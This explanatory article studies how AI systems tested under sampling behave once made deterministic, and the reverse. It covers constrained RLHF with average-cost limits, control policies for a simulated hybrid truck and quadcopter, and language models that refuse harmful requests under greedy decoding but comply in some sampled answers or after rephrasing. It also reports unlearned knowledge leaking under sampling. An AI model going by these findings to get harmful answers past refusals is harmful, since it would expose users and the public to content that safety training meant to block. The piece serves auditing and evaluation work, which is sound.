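A designer could avoid the mismatch by searching only among deterministic policies. McMahan rightly values them for being predictable, since a self-driving car, for example, should not change lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy under average-cost limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, whereas linear programming computes the best stochastic policy efficiently.

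In the chatbot example, a deterministic policy must either always or never answer a given request. If requests also use different amounts of the budget, choosing the most rewarding set that fits is the knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The problem would be easy if items could be divided, and a randomised policy can do the equivalent by answering a request only some of the time.

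In 2024 McMahan proved that an efficient approximation exists, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The algorithm reverses the problem by searching for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a given reward. It includes in the state how much reward the agent still has to earn, and rounds these amounts to limit how many it must check. The resulting policy stays within the cost limit and earns nearly the best possible reward. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy demanded. The method works for average-cost limits and for both kinds of ban.

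It handles only one constraint of these types at a time, and it does not extend to limits on the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, where even a good approximation is provably infeasible to compute in general. It also needs a finite table of states. A language model has far too many possible texts for such a table, and a robot with a camera has far too many possible images. For these systems, the practical course is to train a stochastic policy, switch the randomness off if the product requires it, and test the result again.

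### Average-cost limits in the training of language models

Chatbot developers face the same optimisation problem when they want a model to be both helpful and harmless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained optimisation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with harm scores above 0 for unsafe answers and below 0 for safe ones.

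Their stated goal was for every possible answer to score 0 or less. They judged this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also describes the requirement on every answer as hard to solve with neural networks, and the limit on the average as a relaxation of it.

The training maximises helpfulness minus λ times cost, and automatically adjusts the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. While the average cost is over its limit, λ rises and the model learns mainly to avoid harm. When the average falls below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was −3 rather than 0, which left a margin of safety. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 2.45% of the model's answers on a test set as harmful, down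 from 53.08% for the original model.

Dai and colleagues enforced the limit on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, but their charts of harm scores show greedy answers. The limit and the charts therefore describe different output distributions, and neither describes the model at a temperature of 1. If a developer reports training a model to a cost limit, an auditor should ask which decoding rule the training used, and still measure the cost under the deployed rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, points out that approximation and sampling errors can leave the average cost above the limit even under the training rule.

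Later methods change how developers enforce the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires statistical confidence that the average cost is within that limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during decoding, so a test of the model without this decoding method would not measure its effect.

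*Safety as a Budget* (2026) starts from two limits that an operator might set. The model should help with at most a few percent of harmful requests and refuse at most a few percent of legitimate ones. The second limit belongs in almost any chatbot requirement, because a model that refuses everything meets every limit on harm. The paper also shows that an inaccurate judge can spoil the training. One automatic scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the weight on refusals kept climbing even though the actual rate of wrongful refusals was only 2%. The finished model was harmful 7.6% of the time, hardly better than the 8.9% from standard training.

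### Prompts that an average can hide

The chatbot with four requests met its limit of 0.4 even though it answered one harmful request every time. Safe RLHF also penalises departures from the original model, which should spread the harm more evenly, but a limit on average harm still allows a prompt that always gets an unsafe response.

Negative scores make the problem worse, because an extremely cautious answer to one question can offset a harmful answer to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives an example with two prompts, whose answers score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, well within a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe.

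Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. They applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, and reached an average cost of −6.92, well inside the limit. Yet only 76.74% of individual answers were within it. Their method counts every negative score as 0, so safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. This raised the figure to 91.46%. GPT-4o, which they used as a second judge, was stricter and rated 45.91% of answers as safe with Safe RLHF and 68.60% with their method.

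The experiment shows that a good average can coexist with many unsafe answers. Because it drew only one answer per prompt, it doesn't show whether particular prompts always produce unsafe answers. A prompt that failed once may fail every time or one time in ten, and telling these cases apart requires sampling each prompt repeatedly.

Other researchers have tried to control the worst outcomes rather than the average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes models under limits on the probability of violation. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's costs would be no higher at any quantile, so its median answer, its worst 5% and its worst 1% would all be at least as safe as the reference model's. Developers can give the worst quantiles extra weight, as a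 medical product might require.

Chittepu and colleagues train with a looser constraint than this ideal. It adds up the improvements across quantiles, counting any quantile that got worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a threshold. A large gain for typical answers could in principle satisfy it despite a worse tail, and they acknowledge that their measure does not by itself certify the ideal. The distribution also pools all prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 always gets an unsafe answer, it affects only the worst 0.01% of outcomes.

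The direct remedy is to set the limit for each prompt separately, requiring P(C(x, y) > 0 given x) ≤ δ for every x in the test set. A pooled limit can be much looser. If 10 out of 1,000 prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, the pooled harm rate is 1%, which meets a 1% limit, but each of those ten prompts exceeds a 1% per-prompt limit by a factor of 100. Testing the per-prompt limit takes many more samples. When an auditor can't collect enough for the whole set, a reasonable compromise is a pooled limit for all prompts and a per-prompt limit for the most dangerous ones.

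### Limits on distance from a reference model

Developers sometimes argue that a new model is safe because it has stayed close to an older one that passed its audit. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = E[log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)]

The average is over outputs sampled from the new model. Dai and colleagues subtract a multiple of this log ratio from the reward at every token to keep the model from drifting too far during training.

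A limit on KL divergence can hold for the sampled model and fail for its mode. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 55% of the time and complies 45% of the time, using one fixed answer for each, and further training swaps the two percentages. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.02, which is within a limit of 0.05. Under greedy decoding, the reference model always refuses and the new model always complies. The divergence of the new greedy version from the sampled reference is 0.80, sixteen times the limit.

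Turning off sampling can make even an unchanged model break such a limit. Take the earlier model, whose leading token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps. When sampled, the model has zero divergence from itself. Its greedy version always produces the same text, which has a probability of 0.00003 under sampling, so the divergence is 10.5.

A small divergence provides some assurance about sampled outputs. Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of any behaviour can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a change of about 10 percentage points, which is how much the refusal rate changed in the first example. A change of that size may be tolerable when the harm rate is 30%, but it is far too large when the requirement is 1 in 1,000. The inequality also does not limit changes in the greedy output. An auditor can therefore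 expect a model close to an audited one to have similar sampled behaviour, but should still test it against the original requirement.

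## Control policies that keep their limits only while they are random

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has to try different actions to find out which work, so engineers usually add random noise to its actions during training. If the controller must stay within a limit, they measure violations on these noisy runs and raise the penalty until the runs comply. Then they deploy the deterministic version, which usually takes the mean action.

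Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain that real applications often require a deterministic controller for reliability, safety and traceability. Engineers could train one without noise from the start, but it would explore only as far as random events in its surroundings pushed it. With one existing method of this kind, halving the guaranteed error takes about 260,000 times as many training runs. Montenegro and colleagues' method, which trains with noise and removes it at the end, takes roughly 64 to 256 times as many, depending on the assumptions.

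### How far the outcome can move when the noise stops

Rownak and colleagues studied a hybrid truck whose battery must finish each trip within a narrow band of charge. They measure a violation as the distance between the final charge and the band, so it is zero anywhere inside. Their theorem bounds the violation of the deterministic version:

violation without noise ≤ average violation with noise + ½ × C × (sum of the variances of all the actions)

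The sum covers every continuous action at every step of the trip. C bounds the curvature, or how sharply the outcome bends as the actions change. If the outcome is a straight-line function of the actions, C is zero.

The proof starts by averaging the outcomes of the noisy runs. This average outcome misses the allowed band by no more than the runs miss it on average, because misses above and below the band cancel when the outcomes are averaged, but the sizes of the misses don't. If half the runs end one point above the band and half end one point below it, the average outcome is inside the band, but the average violation is one point.

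The next step compares the average outcome with the outcome of the mean actions. Small noise changes the outcome by a slope term plus a curvature term. The slope term averages to zero because the noise does, so the two outcomes differ by at most C/2 times the summed variance. Moving an outcome changes its distance from the band by no more than the size of the move, so adding this maximum difference to the average violation gives the bound.

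When the outcome is linear in the actions, the average outcome equals the outcome of the mean actions. The deterministic version then violates the limit by no more than the sampled runs do on average.

When an outcome is nonlinear in the actions, removing a controller's noise can push the outcome far outside its limits. Suppose the outcome is the mean of 1,000 squared actions and must lie between 0.20 and 0.30. The controller draws each action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The outcome is then typically within about 0.01 of 0.25, and only about one run in 75,000 misses the band. Without noise, every action is 0, so the outcome is 0 and every run misses the band by 0.20.

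In this example, C is 0.002 and the variances add up to 250, so the last term of the bound is 0.25. The outcome was 0.05 inside the band's lower edge, and it does move by 0.25 when the noise stops. Drawing a million sampled runs instead of a hundred would only make an auditor more certain of a result that doesn't apply to the shipped controller.

Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the last term from 0.25 to 0.0025. But Rownak and colleagues keep the noise above a minimum level during training, so for a nonlinear outcome their bound always allows some violation.

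The theorem sets only an upper limit on the violation, so the actual violation may well be zero. The paper gives no numerical value of C for the truck, so the bound shows how a gap can arise but can't be used to predict its size. The theorem also assumes that the sequence of engine starts and stops stays fixed, but switching off the randomness can change when the engine runs.

The theorem also simplifies by treating the mean actions as a fixed plan. A real controller reacts to the battery level, so noise early in the trip changes its later mean actions. The same proof works for such a controller if C measures the curvature of the outcome as a function of the noise, including the effect of those reactions, but this curvature is harder to calculate.

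### The truck experiment

The simulated truck's controller turns the engine on or off, sets its power, and sets how much ammonia to dose into the exhaust treatment. The battery must finish within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. The controller also has to balance six goals, including low fuel use, low battery ageing and low emissions. An operator can weight these goals differently, and Rownak and colleagues tested 32 sets of weights.

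They trained their controller ten times on four routes and tested it on those routes and two others. They compared it with a baseline that uses a second neural network, called a critic, to predict future costs. Their own method compares 48 simultaneous runs of the same route with each other instead of using a critic. Both methods handle the battery limit the same way.

Near the end of training, the baseline met the limit in 99.9% of sampled runs and the proposed method in 99.7%. The table shows how many of the 32 settings ended in the band with the noise off, averaged over the ten trainings.

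| Route | Used in training? | Proposed method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty transient cycle | Yes | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| Highway cycle | Yes | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| First recorded route | Yes | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| Second recorded route | Yes | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| Monitoring cycle | No | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Third recorded route | No | 26.7 | 5.1 |

The third recorded route has by far the largest difference, but the cause is unclear. The 99.9% figure comes from training, and Rownak and colleagues report no sampled test on this route, so the baseline might have failed there even with its noise on. An unseen route also doesn't always make the baseline do much worse, since it nearly matched the proposed method on the monitoring cycle, which was also unseen.

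The highway cycle gives cleaner evidence because both methods trained on it. In two of the baseline's ten trainings, 26 and 30 of the 32 settings, respectively, ended 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points below the band. Yet more than 99.7% of sampled runs on that route had met the limit.

Even on the highway cycle, both the noise and the cost weights changed between training and testing. Training used equal weights a quarter of the time and otherwise drew them at random. The 32 test settings include extreme ones that put all the weight on one cost or split it between two. With six costs there are at most 21 such settings, so they may explain some of the 26 or 30 failures, but not all.

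The comparison is also between two training methods, but an auditor needs to know how one controller's behavior changes when its noise is turned off. The auditor can test this by running the same controller both with and without noise, on the same routes and with the same settings. If nothing else changes, any difference beyond chance must come from the noise.

Passing the sampled test during training can contribute to the problem. In this method, the weight on the penalty for missing the band rises by 3% after an update with any violation and falls by 1% after an update with none. Once the noisy runs comply, the weight keeps shrinking until little prevents the deterministic version from drifting out of the band. Rownak and colleagues therefore set a minimum weight.

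In a variant without the minimum weight, the weights fell to between 2% and 11% of their starting values, and the deterministic version stayed in the band on every route for only 20 updates. This is thin evidence that the minimum helps, because each variant was trained only once, and that number ranged from 0 to 200 across the variants with different minimum weights. In another variant, without the extra reward that guides the battery towards the band, about 88% of sampled runs still met the limit, but the deterministic version finished as much as 12 percentage points below the band.

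Results from other tasks are less direct. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems such as scheduling power plants. On six of the eight problems they discuss, at least one algorithm's costs differed greatly between the end of training and a separate evaluation. They suggest causes such as learning from outdated data and unstable penalties, so the differences don't isolate the effect of noise. The differences are still a reason to test the finished controller instead of relying on training figures.

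### When switching off the noise is safe

Montenegro and colleagues prove that removing the noise changes the average cost only slightly under certain conditions. The random policy must consist of a deterministic policy plus noise that averages to zero. A small change in the policy must also cause at most a proportionally small change in average cost. The difference between the two versions is then limited by

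|average cost without noise − average cost with noise| ≤ L × σ × √d

Here σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of controls, and L bounds how quickly the average cost can change. Suppose L is 2, σ is 0.1 and the machine has four controls. Removing the noise can then change the average cost by at most 0.4, so if the limit is 10, the deterministic version is guaranteed to comply when the true sampled average is 9.6 or less. L can be much larger for long runs, because noise enters at every step.

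This bound shrinks in proportion to the size of the noise. The truck bound shrinks with the square of that size, so it is tighter when the noise is small, but it applies only when the outcome has limited curvature. This bound allows kinks, as long as the average cost never jumps.

Montenegro and colleagues also prove that their training method approaches the best deterministic policy that meets the limits. The proof requires stronger assumptions, including that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. It also requires a suitable deterministic optimum, which may not exist when the limits are on average cost. The noise must be about as small as the error the engineer will accept, and the researchers acknowledge that noise this small may be impractical because it slows learning.

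In the experiments, switching off the noise did little harm and sometimes helped. In a small grid world, rewards and costs barely changed. In a simple continuous control task, removing the noise from the actions lowered the cost enough to keep the policy consistently within its limit. The deterministic versions also violated the limit less in a simulated robot task.

They then trained simulated swimming and hopping robots at five noise levels, with variances from 0.01 to 1. The cost was the energy used by the controls. The gap between the noisy and deterministic versions grew with the noise, but an intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic policy, so an engineer who chooses the smallest noise to minimize the gap may get a worse policy.

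The type of limit helps explain why these results look much better than the truck's. If energy use grows with the square of an action, noise raises the average energy use, so removing the noise helps when the limit is only a maximum. The example with 1,000 squared actions would also pass easily if it only had to stay below 0.30, but it fails because 0 is below the band's lower edge. An auditor should therefore be especially careful with two-sided limits, such as a battery level, a temperature range or a position in a lane.

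### The mean action and the most probable action

The safety of a deterministic version of a policy can depend on whether it takes the mean action or the most probable one. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and its policy steers 20 degrees left with probability 0.55 and 20 degrees right with probability 0.45. Both swerves avoid the obstacle. The mean action is to steer 2 degrees left, which hits the obstacle, while the most probable action is the left swerve.

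A sampled test would find no crashes here. Neither bound rules out the crash, because a swing of 20 degrees to either side counts as a lot of noise around a nearly straight course.

A policy's most probable action can be less safe than an action sampled from it. Suppose a car nearing a junction needs at least 30% of its braking force to stop in time. Its policy applies no braking with probability 0.4, and 50%, 60% or 70% braking with probability 0.2 each. The most probable action is not to brake, so the car runs into the junction. A sampled action fails 40% of the time. The mean action is 36% braking, which stops the car.

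In a bell-shaped distribution, the average action and the most likely action are the same, but the shipped controller can still behave differently from the sampled one when software clips actions to what the machine can do. Suppose an engine's power setting must lie between 0 and 1, and the policy draws it with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5. The software changes draws above 1 to 1 and draws below 0 to 0, so the engine's average setting is about 0.75. With the noise off, the engine runs at 0.9, a fifth more power than its average in the sampled test. An auditor should therefore log the settings that reach the machine as well as the ones the policy chooses.

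### Safety from a restricted set of actions

The choice between sampled and deterministic actions matters much less when every available action is safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a simulated quadcopter. The learned policy chooses from a fixed list of gain settings instead of commanding the motors directly. These settings determine how strongly a conventional controller corrects errors in position, speed and tilt.

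The method defines a safe region and allows only settings that keep the quadcopter inside it from any starting point in the region. A quadcopter that starts in the region is therefore still there after the policy's first choice, and after every later one. Any sequence of allowed settings is safe, whether or not the policy picks them at random.

Tsai and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a setting. The greedy version always took the setting with the highest estimated long-term reward. Two others chose at random some of the time, one in 10% of choices and the other in 30%, and the last always chose at random. They ran each version in 40 ten-second simulated flights, and none of the 160 flights broke a safety limit. The average peak pitch (forward or backward tilt) was about 10 degrees for all four, and the highest peak ranged from 18.0 degrees for the greedy version to 18.8 for the fully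 random one.

Performance did depend on the choice rule. The greedy version changed settings about 27 times per run and earned the highest reward, while the fully random version changed them 987 times and earned the lowest. Randomness made the flight less efficient but caused no recorded violations.

Forty clean runs are weak evidence on their own, since a controller that fails 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing them. Most of the assurance has to come from the proof, which has a gap. Tsai and colleagues prove stability for each setting separately, and the shape of the safe region can differ between settings. A quadcopter inside the region for one setting may be outside the region for the next, so the proof doesn't fully cover switching. They also require the controller to hold each setting for a minimum time, which reduces switching but doesn't close the gap. An auditor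 of such a design should ask for a proof that one region works for every setting on the list.

The auditor should also check that the shipped controller picks its actions from the list. Greedy and random selection both do this, but an average of two listed actions may not be on the list. If the list contains only a left swerve and a right swerve, their average steers the car into the obstacle.

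## Language models that refuse under greedy decoding and comply when sampled

A chatbot's greedy answer to a harmful request is nearly always a refusal, but some of its sampled answers may comply. Published figures for this disagreement range from around 1% to over 99%, mostly because studies count different things.

### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One asks for an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a refusal. Five open models responded to each request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

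| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's greedy figure of 1.6% amounts to five requests, and Olmo-3-7B's 0.3% to one. The models' safety ranking also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B at first looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but looked less safe after 1,000 samples per request. Some of the rise in compliance may come from judge errors, which also accumulate over 10,000 answers.

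A model's harm rate can also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated Qwen2.5-7B's harm rate at 0.0002 for the original wording and 0.45 for the most harmful rephrasing. An auditor who saw only a safe greedy answer to the original wording would learn very little about how the model answers users who ask the same thing in other words.

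### Separating the decoding rule from the number of tries

The experiment changes both the decoding rule and the number of tries, so it can't show how much each contributes. If all 313 requests had a harm rate of 1 in 7,400, ten thousand samples per request would find a harmful answer for about 74% of them, which matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B. But one sample per request would find no harmful answers about 96% of the time, and the model would look safer than it did under greedy decoding, where it failed five times.

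In practice, harm rates differ between requests, and requests that produce harmful answers under greedy decoding probably also produce them often under sampling. But even if many requests produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, a single sample may be no more dangerous than a greedy answer. To measure the effect of the decoding rule alone, an auditor has to compare how often greedy answers and single samples are harmful.

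In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) compare refusals under greedy decoding and sampling in seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and drew ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures. For the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, they measured how often a sample was also a coherent refusal.

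At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the refusals seen under greedy decoding remained refusals. The rate ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one benchmark to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. Some of the remaining 8.1% was incoherent text, so fewer than one refusal in twelve became a real answer on a single try. With ten tries, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal, depending on the model.

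These figures probably overstate the danger for most products. Temperature 2 is twice the fixed setting of the leading hosted models. Also, some of the refused prompts were harmless questions the model should have answered, so not refusing them could be an improvement.

Howard and colleagues also sampled responses to prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of these responses were harmful.

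Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) made an earlier comparison in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, which introduced the first formal framework for evaluating a language model's whole output distribution. They gave a harmful request to each of three older open models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, sampled 1,024 answers from each, and scored them for toxicity with a classifier. The average sampled score was higher than the greedy score for all three models.

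Drawing more samples makes an average more precise but doesn't tend to raise it, so this difference comes from the decoding rule. However, the charts of these averages cover only one request per model, which is too few to estimate the typical size of the effect.

### Refusals that flip between runs

Another way to measure the disagreement is to count the prompts that a model refuses in some runs and answers in others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

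Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one verdict across the 20 runs. Counting only the five runs at temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. At temperature 0 it was still 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences on the hardware. Llama-3.1-8B produced identical text across seeds for 73.4% of prompts at temperature 0, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 17.6%.

Many flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, not full compliance. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of prompts that flip falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Up to a third of the flips may also reflect disagreements about labels rather than changes in the model's behaviour.

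How consistently a model refuses or complies with a request depends heavily on the topic. Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same verdict. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. An auditor concerned with weapons or self-harm should therefore not rely on an overall flip rate, since it may mostly reflect requests for song lyrics and book passages.

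More flips don't necessarily mean more harm. Llama-3.1-8B complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of its answers, compared with 5.9% across all temperatures. Larsen suggests some answers at this temperature may be too incoherent to count as compliance. Another possible reason is that a model with a 60% chance of complying when sampled can comply every time under greedy decoding.

Sampling can flip many decisions without changing the average compliance rate. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding and refuses the rest. Under sampling, it answers 20 of the requests half the time and always refuses the other 80. The average is 10% with both methods, but with five samples per request, about 19 of the 100 requests will get both a refusal and an answer.

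In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at temperatures from 0 to 1, collecting about 322,000 responses. The average success rate of harmful requests could change only modestly with temperature, while the share of decisions that flipped reached 53.0% among vulnerable models at temperature 1.

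They also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The strongest compression lowered the success rate of harmful requests or left it unchanged for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Compression and higher temperatures mostly did not amplify each other's effects.

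### Why the first few tokens matter so much

A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". Once a model has written those words, a refusal is by far the most natural way to continue. If sampling instead produces the first words of a helpful answer, the most natural continuation may be the rest of that answer.

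*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment" and gives two pieces of evidence for it. First, the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was largely concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. Second, promoting a simple refusal phrase at the start of answers was enough to make a model without safety training about as safe as a safety-trained one.

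As a simplified example, suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal phrase with probability 0.999 and a helpful phrase with probability 0.001. It always refuses after the refusal phrase, and it gives a harmful answer 80% of the time after the helpful phrase. For simplicity, the 80% is the same at every temperature.

| Decoding rule | Harm rate | Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10 samples | Chance in 10,000 samples |
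|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.00008% | 0.0008% | 0.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 99.97% |
| Temperature 2 | 2.5% | 22% | Nearly 100% |
| Temperature 1 with top-p of 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from temperature 1 to 2 multiplies the harm rate by about 30, because high temperatures raise small probabilities the most. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 removes the harm, because the probability of the refusal phrase alone exceeds the threshold. A real model has many possible openings, so the effects will be less clear-cut. But the example shows why two tests of the same model with different sampling settings can give very different results.

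A sample can depart from the usual refusal opening and still refuse. In Howard and colleagues' analysis of Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2, 43% of samples for refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. Yet only about 7% of samples failed to refuse in the main experiment on the same benchmark, so many of the unusual openings must still have led to a refusal.

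A model can also switch between refusing and complying partway through an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow alignment to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, but finds that a model can still switch to complying after it has begun to refuse. A judge therefore needs to see the whole answer. Howard and colleagues cut answers off after 128 tokens, which could hide some late switches in either direction.

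Developers can make sampling safer by using the regular openings of refusals. Howard and colleagues' method first generates the greedy answer and compares its opening with a list of known refusals. If they match, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the model discards the text and samples normally. This raised the share of greedy refusals that remain refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. For a product built this way, a greedy test is informative about refusals, because users usually receive the greedy refusal.

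### Studies in which temperature changes little

Some researchers have found that greedy tests represent sampled behaviour well. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines how refusals break down when an operator compresses a model's cache, the memory of earlier tokens that the model uses while writing. The main tests used greedy decoding, and the researchers then repeated them on four models by sampling with three random seeds at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9.

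The rate at which refusals flipped stayed within five percentage points of the greedy result in all 12 sampled runs. The largest difference, 4.66 points, was a decrease, and the largest average increase for any model was 0.31 points. The researchers conclude that greedy decoding closely estimates the flip rate.

That is good evidence about whether compression damages refusals on average, which was the question they studied, but it doesn't show that rare harmful answers are absent. The sampling settings were also mild, and a top-p of 0.9 often rules out unlikely openings.

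*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found mixed effects of temperature in an experiment on one model, Llama-2-7B, with prompts from three existing jailbreak methods. The paper also tested whether ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot what role to play, change how often jailbreaks work.

For the first method, success rates stayed between 0% and 18%, and temperature had no clear effect on the differences between system prompts. For the second, the success rate in the model's default state rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, while the differences between system prompts shrank. For the third, these differences were small at temperature 0 and grew as the temperature rose. A greedy test would therefore have exaggerated the system prompt's influence for the second method and understated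 it for the third.

Park and colleagues also gave seven models harmful requests without a jailbreak. At temperature 0, none of these requests succeeded under any system prompt. Angell and colleagues' results for two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, show that a near-zero success rate under greedy decoding is weak evidence of how a model will respond across thousands of samples.

### Knowledge that unlearning seems to remove

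Greedy tests can also mislead auditors about unlearning, training that aims to remove specific knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a model. A model may stop giving the information in its greedy answers but still give it in some samples.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. The true probability could be lower, because an upper bound allows for sampling error.

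On a second benchmark, TOFU, which consists of questions about fictional authors, greedy decoding was a better guide to average leakage. For two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the greedy answer overlapped with the correct answer about as much as the average sampled answer did, though individual samples varied considerably. A greedy test would have been good enough to check whether these methods kept average leakage under a limit, but not to check that the model never reveals the information.

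*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how leakage grows with the number of samples. It also used TOFU, with a small Llama model, and drew 200 samples per question at temperature 1 without truncation. The table shows the share of questions for which an automatic judge marked at least one of k samples correct.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
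| Retrained without the information | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The second row is a reason for caution, because that model never saw the information, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 samples. Lucky guesses and judge errors are the likely explanations.

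A question from another of their benchmarks shows how such a guess can happen. The task is to name the number that will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. The retrained model's greedy answer was nonsense, but one of its 64 samples gave 669, which isn't hard to guess from the question.

An auditor should compare an unlearned model with a control that never had the information. After 128 samples, the NPO model's leakage was 12 percentage points above the control's, which suggests that some knowledge remained. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the control, so the fact that their leakage rose with more samples isn't evidence of remaining knowledge. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO on a single try but more after 128 samples.

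Top-p had a larger effect than temperature. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1. With no truncation, it rose clearly even at a temperature of 0.2. This is probably because a top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so the output is close to greedy. An auditor who samples with such a low top-p is in effect testing modal outputs.

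Reisizadeh and colleagues explain the leaks much as others explain failed refusals. Greedy decoding suppresses the first token of the sensitive answer, but sampling sometimes draws it, which makes the remaining tokens very likely. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) similarly reports that top-k sampling could extract more than 800 times as many email addresses as greedy decoding.

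### Which models the evidence covers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. The largest model in Howard and colleagues' comparison has 27 billion parameters, and Larsen lists larger and closed models as untested. None of these studies compares greedy and sampled refusals for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and outside researchers can't currently make that comparison through the companies' APIs.

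Predicting a model's safety from its size would be risky. The smallest model in Angell and colleagues' experiment was by far the least safe, but the largest model in Howard and colleagues' experiment had the lowest rate of preserved refusals on any benchmark. Differences in safety training may matter more than size.

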